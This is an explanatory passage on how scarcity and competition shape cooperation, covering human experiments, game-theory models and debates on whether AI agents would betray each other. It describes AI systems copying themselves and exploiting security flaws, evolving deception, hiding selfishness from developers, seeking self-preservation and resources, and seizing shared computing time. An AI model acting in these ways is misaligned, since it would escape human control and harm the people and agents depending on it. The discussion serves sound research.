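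Expecting harm was the best predictor of causing it. The review *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) describes an experiment in which a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. The rate of destruction reached 78% when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one player had it. In other experiments, between 11% and 16% of people destroyed money even when nobody could hurt them. Fear of the other player seems to explain much of the destruction, though some people apparently like destroying money.

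The same herders played a public goods game in groups of three. Each started with ten dollars, and every dollar contributed paid fifty cents to each of the three members, so the giver lost fifty cents and the group as a whole gained fifty. Herders in the dry area contributed 4.73 dollars on average and those in the greener area 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can gain something together, but become spiteful when only their relative standing is at stake.

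It is harder to show that scarcity caused the spite. Spiteful people probably didn't ruin the dry land or drift there, because soil type explains why it is drier and herders need permission to move. But the researchers could not assign people to areas, and they compared only two, so some other difference between the areas could be responsible. Jeon and Mago cite a similar result among Syrian refugees, who destroyed more money in camp districts with fewer facilities. This is also a correlation, but finding it in two such different places makes scarcity a more plausible cause.

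### A shared supply that runs low

People in the dry area faced both poverty and competition for pasture. An experiment can change the size of a shared supply without changing the players' own circumstances. In *Does the Paradox of Plenty Exist?*, Leibbrandt and Lynham (2017) did this with 258 participants. Groups of three shared a pool of either $20 or $100 for up to five rounds. In each round, every member could claim any amount. Up to a fifth of the original pool then moved from what was left into an account that earned 50% interest, which the three split equally at the end. If nobody claimed anything, a $20 pool became $30, or $10 each. If all three tried to take the whole pool in the first round, each got $6.67.

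The larger pool made people greedier. In the first round, participants claimed an average of 68% of the $100 pool and 37% of the $20 pool. Some people tried to take everything: 58% did so with the large pool and 26% with the small one.

In other sessions, the members first voted on how much of the pool to put out of reach. This reversed the pattern. The average payments show how much of the possible gain from restraint each kind of group achieved:

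| Pool | No vote | Vote to limit claims |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 14% | 64% |
| $100 | 3% | 80% |

Participants with the small pool were about three times as likely to vote for no protection as those with the larger pool. People seem to have been more willing to vote for a rule when there was more to protect.

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the size of the pool must have caused the difference. But the result doesn't show that scarcity makes people cooperative. Nobody in the laboratory needed the money to get by, and a bigger pool is a bigger temptation, which is different from everyone having enough. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that contestants on the television show *Golden Balls*, who play a prisoner's dilemma for sums that can be very large, also cooperated less when more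 money was at stake.

Some experiments come closer to a real shortage by giving users a shared supply that will run out unless they hold back. *The Effects of Growing Groups and Scarcity* reports that Ugandan fishers from Lake Victoria did not reduce their catch when the stock in the game was scarce or when more users joined, and that the stock ran out quickly when both happened together. In *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015) had Ethiopian forest users decide how many trees to cut. Those who started with a scarce forest cooperated less, while those with more trees seemed more likely to settle into reciprocating each other's restraint. Earlier studies had conflicting results. Prediger and colleagues cite one in which university students took less from a scarce pool, and another in which people living along a Colombian watershed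 cooperated less after a severe shortage.

How fast a resource regrows matters, as well as how much of it there is. In the model in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, a resource that regrows quickly enough survives even if all its users act only in their own interest, so they face no dilemma. Slower growth leads to depletion. In laboratory tests, good management required both favourable conditions like these and enough group members willing to follow a costly rule.

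People also care why a supply has run short. *Does scarcity induce hostility?* (Geschwind and Graf Lambsdorff, 2025), a laboratory experiment described in the University of Passau's *Scarcity and Conflict*, found that participants became more hostile towards players who had caused a shortage by taking too much, and less hostile when the environment had caused it. This resembles the response to cheats that we would expect from reciprocity.

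Resource games can be misleading about what causes a change in behaviour. *Introducing and Terminating Monetary Incentives in Non-Regenerating Forests* (Hoenow, Bensch and Kirk, 2026) reports a game played by 518 farmers in 25 villages in northern Namibia, in which the forest did not grow back between rounds. Farmers cleared less of it once the researchers introduced payments for conservation or fees for clearing. But clearing fell by a similar amount among farmers who faced neither. Without that comparison group, the incentives would have appeared to work. The researchers suspect that the game's design caused the decline, and advise against generalising from such games to other settings.

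### Being ranked against one's partners

Researchers can separate the effects of ranking from those of shortage by keeping the game the same and changing only whom the players have to beat. In *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*, West and colleagues (2006) had people play the prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes. A player's chance of a prize depended on outscoring members of their own group in one condition, and players across all the groups in the other. Cooperating raises a partner's score in both conditions, but this helps a direct rival much more when the contest is within the group.

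People cooperated less when the competition was within the group, as West and colleagues had predicted. The opportunities to gain points by cooperating had not changed, so a shortage of points cannot explain the result. People evidently adjust to the scale of competition even in a short game.

Local competition can also make people pay to harm others. PsyPost reported on an experiment in which players could spend some of their own money to make others lose more. They did so when competing with a small subset of the players, but not when competing with everyone in the game.

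People cooperate more within their group when groups compete with each other. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found this among 192 students playing a public goods game, even though the groups changed after every round, so nobody could build a relationship. Average earnings rose too. The competition need not be for money. In *The enemy of my enemy*, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some also competed against other pairs in a tournament with no prize money. The tournament raised cooperation by 16 percentage points, and the effect grew as players gained experience.

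Some people compete even when nobody is ranking them, much as Meegan's students thought they were competing for grades that were not limited. In *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment* (Niella, Stier-Moses and Sigman, 2016), most participants competed in a game where competing was a poor strategy. Cooperation rose after the researchers reminded them that competing might not be the best strategy, which suggests that many had never considered cooperating.

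All these contests were brief. Evidence on longer ones comes from Chile, where the government guaranteed a university place to the top 15% of pupils in certain disadvantaged schools, ranked by grades within each school. It chose 64 of these schools at random from those eligible. Kosse, Rajan and Tincani (2023), in *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality*, compared pupils at the 64 schools, who had competed with their classmates for the guaranteed places for two years, with pupils at 64 eligible schools outside the programme. The final sample had 5,371 pupils.

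Pupils in the programme reported less trust and less willingness to return favours, and there was weaker evidence that they were less altruistic. The difference was still there four years later and extended to people who had never been their rivals. These results come from survey answers, and pupils who say they trust people less might not act differently. The schools also offered about two hours of orientation classes a month, but these seem unlikely to have reduced trust.

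The Chilean case is useful because the guaranteed places were additional to the ordinary ones. Pupils in the programme had more chances of going to university than the others, so a shortage of places can't explain their declining trust, but they had to outdo their classmates to get a guaranteed place. *Competition in the Classroom*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, mentions a possible remedy of ranking disadvantaged pupils across a whole region instead of within each school. A pupil who helped a classmate with an essay would then be helping only one of a great many rivals.

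## What game theory predicts when resources are abundant, shared or limited

The Chilean pupils who had to outrank their classmates came to trust people less, but it is hard to tell how much of that was a sensible response to the incentives. Game theory isolates the incentives by assuming a player that always chooses whatever earns it the most points. Its results apply to any such player, whether natural selection, training or a programmer produced it. Language models may not behave this way, but the theory still provides a baseline. If an agent betrays a partner when the payoffs give it no reason to, something else must be the cause, perhaps its instructions or its training.

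### How long the future has to be

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cares only about points would break any promise to cooperate, because the promise doesn't change the payoffs. In a repeated game, the same player may keep its promise to avoid retaliation.

Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the future, meaning how much a point in the next round is worth now. At a weight of 0.9, a point next round counts as 0.9 and a point in the round after that as 0.81. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

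3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting on a cooperator (5 − 3) divided by the gap between the temptation and punishment payoffs (5 − 1). When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14. When δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 points and defecting is worth 5.67.

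A low weight can mean that a player is impatient or that the game may soon end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics is almost the same in both cases. A perfectly patient player who sees a 40% chance of another round should behave like an impatient one with a weight of 0.4.

If the players know which round is the last, the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection. In the last of ten rounds, neither can be punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people playing long games of fixed length tend to cooperate until the final few rounds. They may not reason this far ahead, or they may suspect that their partner doesn't, and even a slight suspicion can make cooperation worthwhile.

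Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Someone whose partner always defects does best to defect too, so permanent mutual defection is stable at any weight. Whether players cooperate therefore also depends on what they expect of each other. A player who thinks its partner is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until betrayed needs a weight of 0.6, rather than 0.5, before it will risk cooperating. If it thinks there is only a one in ten chance that its partner is cooperative, it needs a weight of 0.85. Two players who would both have returned cooperation can thus end up defecting because each suspects the other, even if neither has an instinct for suspicion.

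Experiments with people support this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers. People were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be stable, but cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was still attractive to someone unsure about their partner. The chance of another round had a larger effect with experience. For one set of payoffs, the paper estimates that raising this chance from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in a person's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found that where cooperation could not be stable, it fell to low levels as people gained experience.

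Mistakes can end cooperation that would otherwise last. Two players who use tit for tat earn 3 points a round until one of them defects by accident, after which they take turns retaliating for many rounds. If accidents keep happening, the players average 2.25 points a round, no better than if both chose at random. When mistakes are rare, players do better with a more forgiving rule.

### When survival is uncertain

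Scarcity can weaken cooperation by making players less likely to survive to later rounds. Suppose a player gives the next round a weight of 0.9, but a resource is so scarce that the player has only a 50% chance of surviving each round, whatever it does. A point in the next round is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold for cooperation. Cooperating is worth 5.45 points and defecting 5.82, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection. The threat would work only if the player had at least a 56% chance of surviving each round. If its partner independently faces the same risk and cannot be replaced, the weight falls to 0.225.

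A program that its operator might shut down at any moment has the same weak reason to protect a partnership, even if it doesn't fear death, because a shutdown would take away the same future points.

This argument assumes that cooperating has no effect on who survives, but a partner may need help to survive. Suppose that in a shortage a player survives if its partner cooperates and has a 50% chance of surviving if its partner defects. Each player also gains 10 extra points if both survive, because neither can do the next job alone. The table adds the expected value of this bonus to the usual payoffs for a single round. It also includes a desperate shortage, in which a player has a 50% chance of surviving with help and 25% without it.

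| Supply | Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful (both always survive) | Cooperate | 13 | 10 |
| | Defect | 15 | 11 |
| Short | Cooperate | 13 | 5 |
| | Defect | 10 | 3.5 |
| Desperate | Cooperate | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| | Defect | 6.25 | 1.63 |

Growing scarcity can first encourage cooperation and then discourage it. When supplies are plentiful, the bonus is safe and defecting is the better choice, as usual. In the ordinary shortage, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, even if the two never play again and so can't retaliate. The interdependence hypothesis about early human foragers rests on the same reasoning. In the desperate shortage, defecting is better again, because the players are unlikely to survive together even if they help each other.

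Bacteria offer a real example of help that matters more in harsh conditions. Some break down antibiotics, and *Oscillatory dynamics in a bacterial cross-protection mutualism* (2016) describes this as cooperation because it can protect neighbouring cells that lack resistance.

### When only rank counts

Now suppose the players care only about the difference between their scores. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave them level, so each is worth 0. A player who defects on a cooperator is 5 ahead. The weight that players must give to future rounds to sustain cooperation becomes (5 − 0)/(5 − 0), or 1. Any impatience, or any chance that the game will end, puts the real weight below 1, so the threat of retaliation can't sustain cooperation. At worst, retaliation returns the players to a tie, which is all that cooperation offered them.

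When two agents compete only for first place, the game is zero-sum, even if the points on offer stay the same. Removing scarcity may therefore not remove the reason to defect. An operator could double every payoff, and the two agents would still be in the same position.

Most rivalry is less extreme. If a player subtracts a fraction *k* of the other's points from its own, the required weight is (2 + 3*k*)/(4 + *k*). This is 0.5 when the player ignores the other's score, 0.78 when it subtracts half, and 1 when it subtracts all of it. The required weight also falls as the number of rivals grows. If a player compares itself with the average of ten others, only one of whom is its partner, the partner's points count for a tenth and the required weight is 0.56. This agrees with the finding that people cooperate more when they compete against a wide field than when they compete against their own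 group.

### When helping is free

Game theory predicts neither betrayal nor help from a payoff-seeking agent that can copy a file for another agent without losing anything. Like Rose and Bill, the agent is indifferent, because neither sharing the file nor lying about having it would change its payoff.

Very small changes can break such a tie. If the file is worth 3 points to the recipient and the sender receives 1% of the group's earnings, sending it gains the sender 0.03 points. If writing the message also takes effort worth 0.05 points, the sender is better off not sending it. Ranking the two agents against each other has a much larger effect, because helping puts the sender 3 points behind.

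Repeated exchange can also break the tie, since an agent that loses nothing by sending gains from any chance of a returned favour. But a group in which nobody ever sends anything is stable too, because no member would gain by sending first. A team of AI agents could therefore have little reason to defect and still never get its work done.

### A pool that regrows

With a fishery or a shared battery, what users take now affects how much there will be later. Ecologists often describe regrowth with the logistic rule, under which a stock *S* grows each round by

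*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*),

where *K* is the most the pool can hold and *r* is how fast it grows when nearly empty. An empty pool has nothing to grow from and a full one has no room, so growth peaks in between, when the pool is half full. Putting *S* = *K*/2 into the formula gives a peak of *rK*/4. This is the most that users can take every round without eventually running the pool down.

Dividing total demand by this peak yield gives the *demand-to-yield ratio*, which Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, use to set the level of scarcity in an experiment with language-model agents. A ratio below 1 means abundance and a ratio above 1 means scarcity. For a pool that holds 100 units and users who want 10 units a round between them, the ratio depends on the growth rate:

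| Growth rate (*r*) | Peak yield (*rK*/4) | Total demand | Ratio | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 0.8 | Abundance |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 1 | Balance |
| 0.33 | 8.25 | 10 | 1.21 | Scarcity |

Even the abundant pool can run out. It starts full and shrinks to about 72 units, where it regrows exactly the 10 units that users take. But if an accident pushes the stock below about 28, it regrows less than 10 and will run out unless users cut back, even though their needs and the growth rate haven't changed. The balanced pool regrows 10 units only at exactly half capacity, so any dip below that level starts a decline.

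Adding users can have the same effect as slowing growth. If four agents each need 2.5 units, adding a fifth agent raises total demand from 10 units to 12.5, the most that the fastest-growing of these pools can yield.

### Why selfish users might preserve a scarce pool

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described how herders who each add animals to a common pasture will ruin it, and called this the "tragedy of the commons". He thought the outcome inevitable, but it looks less so when the herders consider their own future needs.

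The scarce pool in the table is half full and has four users. If each takes the full 2.5 units every round, the pool runs out in round 16, having supplied 158 units in total. If each takes 2 units, the pool lasts indefinitely, but the users' total passes 158 only in round 20. Restraint is therefore better for the group only if its members are patient enough to value a unit in the next round at more than about 0.9 units now.

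A selfish user faces almost the same choice if the others would respond to overuse by taking more themselves. Taking more would gain it half a unit immediately, but it would then get a quarter of a collapsing pool. So it can have a selfish reason to hold back, provided it is patient and believes the others will hold back too.

Even when nobody will retaliate, a user loses something by draining a shared pool it will need later. But it bears only part of the damage, so it is likely to take too much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite results by the economists Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram showing that selfish use can waste some of a resource's value without exhausting it. Gerhard Sorger linked exhaustion to users being sufficiently impatient.

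Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what selfish users would do with a shared energy reserve when demand was 10% or 20% above its peak yield. Users could go without some electricity or buy it from the grid at what the calculation assumed was twice the cost. When selfish users gave the next round 95% as much weight as the current one, they never let the reserve fall below half capacity. When they gave it 90% as much weight, the average shortfall below that level was 36% in the milder shortage and 58% in the more severe one. The exact weight at which shortfalls begin is uncertain, because the calculation considered only fixed rates of use and its solutions were approximate.

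These weights are close enough together that a small risk of dying could lead a user to drain a reserve they would otherwise have preserved. For example, a user with a weight of 0.95 and a 5% risk of dying each round has an effective weight of about 0.90.

### When a shortage changes the payoffs

The examples so far mostly involve players who look ahead. In another group of models, agents don't plan. Behaviour that earns more becomes more common, either because agents who behave that way leave more offspring or because others copy them. In these models, the state of the resource can change the payoffs.

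*Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) simulates organisms that collect food from their surroundings and split in two once they have enough. Defectors also spend energy to steal from others, while cooperators don't steal. In one version, a thief spends 660 units of energy to take up to 970 from its victim. If the victim has at least 970 units, the thief gains 310 overall, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if earlier thefts have left the victim with only 500 units, the thief loses 160.

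As defectors spread, their victims get poorer, until the average theft yields only just as much as the thief spends on it. Neither behaviour then has an advantage, and the two can coexist indefinitely. With other settings, thieves lose more than they gain and the cooperators take over.

In that model, reducing the food supply produced a smaller population with the same mix of cooperators and defectors. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) reports a different result when the size of the population is fixed, as it might be by a shortage of space. In this version, each organism holds either one unit of energy or none, and a defector needs a unit to attack. When food is plentiful, only defectors survive. If attackers lose their unit in half of all attacks, cooperators start to survive once defectors attack about 7.6 times as often as food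 arrives.

The probable reason is that hungry thieves can't spare the resources to attack, and they also rob each other. Scarcity protects the cooperators here by limiting the thieves' attacks, which has little to do with trust, and the cooperators never take over completely. In the model, a shortage can favour peaceful behaviour even among organisms with no memory or foresight, but only where aggression uses up the scarce resource. An AI agent that could delete a rival's files using almost no resources would not face this limit.

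Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, let the resource itself rise and fall. When it is full, the payoffs are those of the usual prisoner's dilemma. When it is exhausted, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting trade places:

| | Full, other cooperates | Full, other defects | Exhausted, other cooperates | Exhausted, other defects |
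|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When the resource is between empty and full, the model blends the two sets of payoffs, so at half full a player gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting. Defectors become more common when the resource is above that level, and cooperators become more common when it is below. In the main example, cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors degrade it, so it recovers whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

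The result is an endless cycle. Defectors spread while the resource is abundant and deplete it. Once it is low, cooperators do better and spread, which restores the resource and gives defectors the advantage again. An observer might think the population cooperative during a recovery but expect betrayal at the peak, even though the rules are the same.

This cycle depends on the assumption that individuals do better by cooperating when the resource is low. That is plausible for bacteria that produce a nutrient when it is scarce, but less obviously true for a hungry fisher deciding whether to leave the last fish in the lake. Weitz and colleagues also tried other payoffs. If defecting is still the better choice when the resource is exhausted, everyone ends up defecting and the resource stays exhausted. The population can avoid this only if a lone cooperator does better than the defectors around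 it when the resource is low. Even then, the population may cycle instead of reaching a steady state.

In Weitz and colleagues' model, the resource recovers only through the work of cooperators, but some resources, such as fish, regrow on their own. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, added natural regrowth and found that simple harvesting doesn't produce cycles. If harvesting is profitable when everyone harvests lightly but not when everyone harvests heavily, the population settles into a stable mix of light and heavy harvesters. As the stock falls, extra effort brings in less, until it only just covers its cost.

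Cycles can return if a way of harvesting becomes more efficient as more people adopt it, for instance through learning from each other. Each rush to exploit the resource then accelerates and overshoots. For cycles to occur in Tilman and colleagues' main model, the resource must also respond slowly compared with changes in behaviour. The agents in these models do not respond to how a particular partner treated them. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) addresses this limitation by letting players adapt to past interactions.

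### Predictions for the four conditions

Binding agreements can change many of these results. Suppose a contract in the original prisoner's dilemma requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to transfer 3 points to that player. A player who cooperates now earns 3 whatever the other player does, while a player who defects earns 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperating is therefore the better choice even in a single round, provided somebody can enforce the contract.

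In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes a theorem that covers contracts, repetition, reputation and mediators (third parties that choose on the players' behalf). Any of these can make an outcome stable if every player strictly prefers it to some stable outcome of the original game. Mutual cooperation qualifies in the prisoner's dilemma because it gives each player 3, while mutual defection, the stable outcome, gives each player 1. No outcome qualifies when two players care only about who is ahead, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Tewolde also warns that a language model may not recognise or choose a cooperative outcome even when one is stable.

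Without binding agreements, the predictions for an agent that cares only about its payoff are as follows:

| Condition | What the agent should do | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rival | Neither harm others nor go out of its way to help them | Ranking favours withholding, while a share of the group's earnings or the hope of a returned favour makes helping worthwhile |
| Shared and ample | Take what it needs and leave others alone | New users, larger needs or a sudden loss can make the supply short |
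| Shared and short | Hold back if it is patient and expects others to hold back, and otherwise take too much | A risk of not surviving favours taking more now, while needing a partner alive favours helping |
| Winner-takes-all | Defect however long the relationship lasts, and drop an ally who no longer helps it win | If fighting could destroy the prize, both sides have a reason to settle |

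## Arguments about whether AI agents have reasons to betray each other

Game theory takes a player's goals as given. It can show that two agents that care only about rank will betray each other, but not whether an AI agent would care about rank, or want more of anything than it already has. Most arguments about what AI agents would want concern AI turning on people, and some are weaker when applied to how AI agents would treat each other.

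### The argument from evolution

Zador and LeCun's essay in Scientific American and the longer treatment by Boudry and Friederich share an argument with four steps:

1. Natural selection that nobody directs tends to produce selfish animals, because an animal that protects itself and gathers resources usually leaves more offspring.
2. Intelligence helps an animal or machine reach its goals but doesn't supply the goals.
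3. AI systems have not gone through undirected selection. People decide which ones to build, keep and copy, and they mostly want helpful ones.
4. AI agents therefore have no inherited urge to get the better of others, unless people give them one.

In support of the second step, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others without making it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them any harder to control.

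Chess programs can be used to support both sides of the argument. They have no ancestors or instincts, yet they play a zero-sum game as competitively as their designers can make them. An AI agent could likewise betray a partner because its task rewards betrayal, whatever its origins. However, chess programs don't try to win anything outside the game.

The third step rests on a comparison with domestic animals. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when people control its breeding. People often put down dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding. Boudry points out that companies similarly hurry to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave his wife.

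This argument is less reassuring about how AI agents would treat each other. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders have made some dogs vicious towards other animals but not towards their owners. A company might similarly want a purchasing agent that is loyal to the company but ready to break its word to a supplier's agent. Selecting agents that please their owners would not prevent that.

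The argument that AI agents lack evolved urges to betray each other also applies to the urges that support cooperation. If Trivers was right, gratitude and guilt evolved along with suspicion, so an agent without evolved urges would lack those too. It might have no desire to betray others and still not help them, even when it would lose nothing by helping.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks rejects the third step. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires the individuals to be alive. Hendrycks thinks AI systems already meet all three, since models differ, successful models have successors that resemble them, and companies drop the less successful ones.

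He expects competition to push companies and armed forces to use whichever agents work best, and an agent with fewer scruples has more ways to get things done. An agent whose only rule is not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected.

Hendrycks also doubts that the usual routes to altruism would apply between AI and people, because an AI far more capable than people would not be related to them and would gain little from any favour they could return. The argument is weaker for AI agents dealing with each other, since two agents of similar ability may be copies of the same model and can often do each other useful favours.

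Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs meet all three conditions, and many breeds are meek. They think the most important difference between AI development and biological evolution is that people choose which AI systems survive. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival products and make large changes on purpose, whereas animals mostly inherit from their parents and change in small steps.

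Companies can also compete fiercely without making aggressive products. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry thinks AI companies have a similar incentive if their customers want safe and accurate systems.

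Passengers have a reason to punish an unsafe airline because they are on the plane, but the victim of a treacherous purchasing agent is the supplier, who didn't choose it. Suppose an agent that breaks its word earns its client 5% more than an honest one, and each kind of agent spreads in proportion to what it earns. Treacherous agents that start as 1% of the market will be the majority after 95 rounds of copying. But if suppliers or regulators catch and remove more than about 5% of them in each round, they will die out. Market selection could thus favour either kind of agent, depending on how often somebody notices a betrayal and penalises whoever benefited from it.

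People can choose badly even when they control how much computing power AI programs get. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. If people reward both real usefulness and a false appearance of it, the programs evolve to have both. For example, a program with 5 points of usefulness and 2 of deception would get more computing power than an honest program with 6 points of usefulness.

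Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. Agents might then deceive people less, but they could still be rewarded for treating other agents badly. If the task is to finish as many jobs as possible on a shared machine, an agent can raise its score by crowding out the others. Harris's programs don't communicate or respond to each other, so the model can't show whether they would betray one another.

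In the model, a program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, which is roughly the average fitness of its descendants, compounded over many generations. A line of programs whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 grows fourfold every two generations, while a line with a steady average of 2.5 grows more than sixfold. Betrayal that benefits agents now could therefore die out if the agents that practise it design poor successors.

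### When nobody controls the breeding

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that undirected selection could make AI systems selfish if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Boudry describes a small-scale example called Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations the programs evolved parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception.

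Tierra is good evidence that the process behind the origin claim can work in software. Its programs had no animal ancestors, and competition for a limited resource was enough to produce exploitation once humans no longer controlled the copying. But the programs were tiny and ran in a sealed environment, and today's AI agents mostly don't reproduce this way.

People disagree about how close AI development has come to that situation. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think AI could move from the first to the second. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about their work, animal breeders select for traits that don't affect their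 control over the animals, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may weaken their control over AI. Imperfect attempts at containment would also favour the systems best able to escape, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems they consider worrying, uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and tests the new versions. Boudry regards this as ordinary breeding, because people set the tests. He also argues that AI systems are less likely to all become selfish because their many users have different tastes and select for different traits, as happened with dogs.

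Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that self-copying makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by what it does, so tests may miss rare failures. If an agent betrays its partner on average once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no betrayal.

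In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genetics. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to use until somebody can measure how far a system has moved from one to the other.

A clever agent might also realise what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, since the agent must already be selfish to have anything to hide. Their reply is fair if the claim is that selection alone makes AI selfish, but weaker if an agent could acquire selfish aims in some other way. There are at least two other ways this might happen.

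### Scarcity that comes from goals

One possible reason for betrayal is that the agent's goal requires resources. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would try to preserve themselves unless their designers built them not to, because a system can't pursue its goals once it is switched off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) lists these aims, which include surviving, becoming more intelligent and acquiring energy, raw materials and computing power.

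If this is right, AI agents can face scarcity without hunger, because an agent's goal determines how much it needs. An agent that has to sort a million records needs only a certain number of hours on a machine, but one whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another hour. Two agents of the second kind will therefore make time scarce on any machine they share, however large.

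The kind of goal matters a great deal. Suppose two agents have agreed to share 100 hours of computing time equally. One of them has a 90% chance of seizing the whole supply if it attacks, but the struggle would waste 20 hours, and the loser would get nothing. What it should do depends on what it wants:

| Stronger agent's goal | If it keeps the agreement | If it attacks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
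| Finish one job that takes 40 hours | Certain to succeed | 90% chance of success | Keep the agreement |
| Do as much computing as possible | 50 hours | 72 hours on average | Attack |
| Be the only agent on the machine | No chance of success | 90% chance of success | Attack |

An agent with a modest goal has nothing to gain by attacking, even when it would probably win. A goal produces rivalry when more is always better or when only one agent can achieve it.

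Agents with unbounded goals can still benefit from a deal. If the stronger agent took 80 hours and left 20, both would do better than by fighting, which would get them 72 and 8 on average. But the stronger agent might later break the deal. If the extra hours made it certain to win a later fight that wasted only 10 hours, it could attack then and get 90. Agents with exclusive goals can't compromise even this much.

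Modest goals aren't always safe either. Two agents that each need 60 of the 100 hours are rivals, even if each request looks reasonable. An agent may also keep acquiring resources to make sure of a goal it will almost certainly reach. If one computer gives it a 99% chance of finishing a job, a second computer that fails independently raises this to 99.99%. To prevent this, the agent's goal must specify what chance of success is good enough.

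Critics doubt that present AI systems have the kind of goals that would give them reasons to betray each other. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. He distinguishes the lasting drives of animals from the narrow, temporary targets of programs, which he thinks involve no sense of self. Estep similarly argues that language models have no final goal of their own and take on whatever goals their users bring.

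This is a good objection to the idea that every capable model is secretly accumulating power. It matters less for betrayal between agents, because a goal that lasts only as long as the task is enough to motivate betrayal. For example, the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue were only trying to get their jobs through.

Estep's own theory suggests that AI agents can also have conflicting interests because their owners do. In this theory, people already acquire energy, money and computing power for their AI systems and protect the systems from interference, which gives the systems most of what Omohundro and Bostrom expected them to seek for themselves. Two agents bidding for the same warehouse on behalf of different companies are rivals even if neither has any goal beyond the auction.

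### What models learn from human writing

An agent might also pick up selfish or suspicious behaviour from people. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, then train it further to be useful. That writing contains a great deal about loyalty, revenge and broken promises, and a model that predicts it well has to learn how people behave in those situations.

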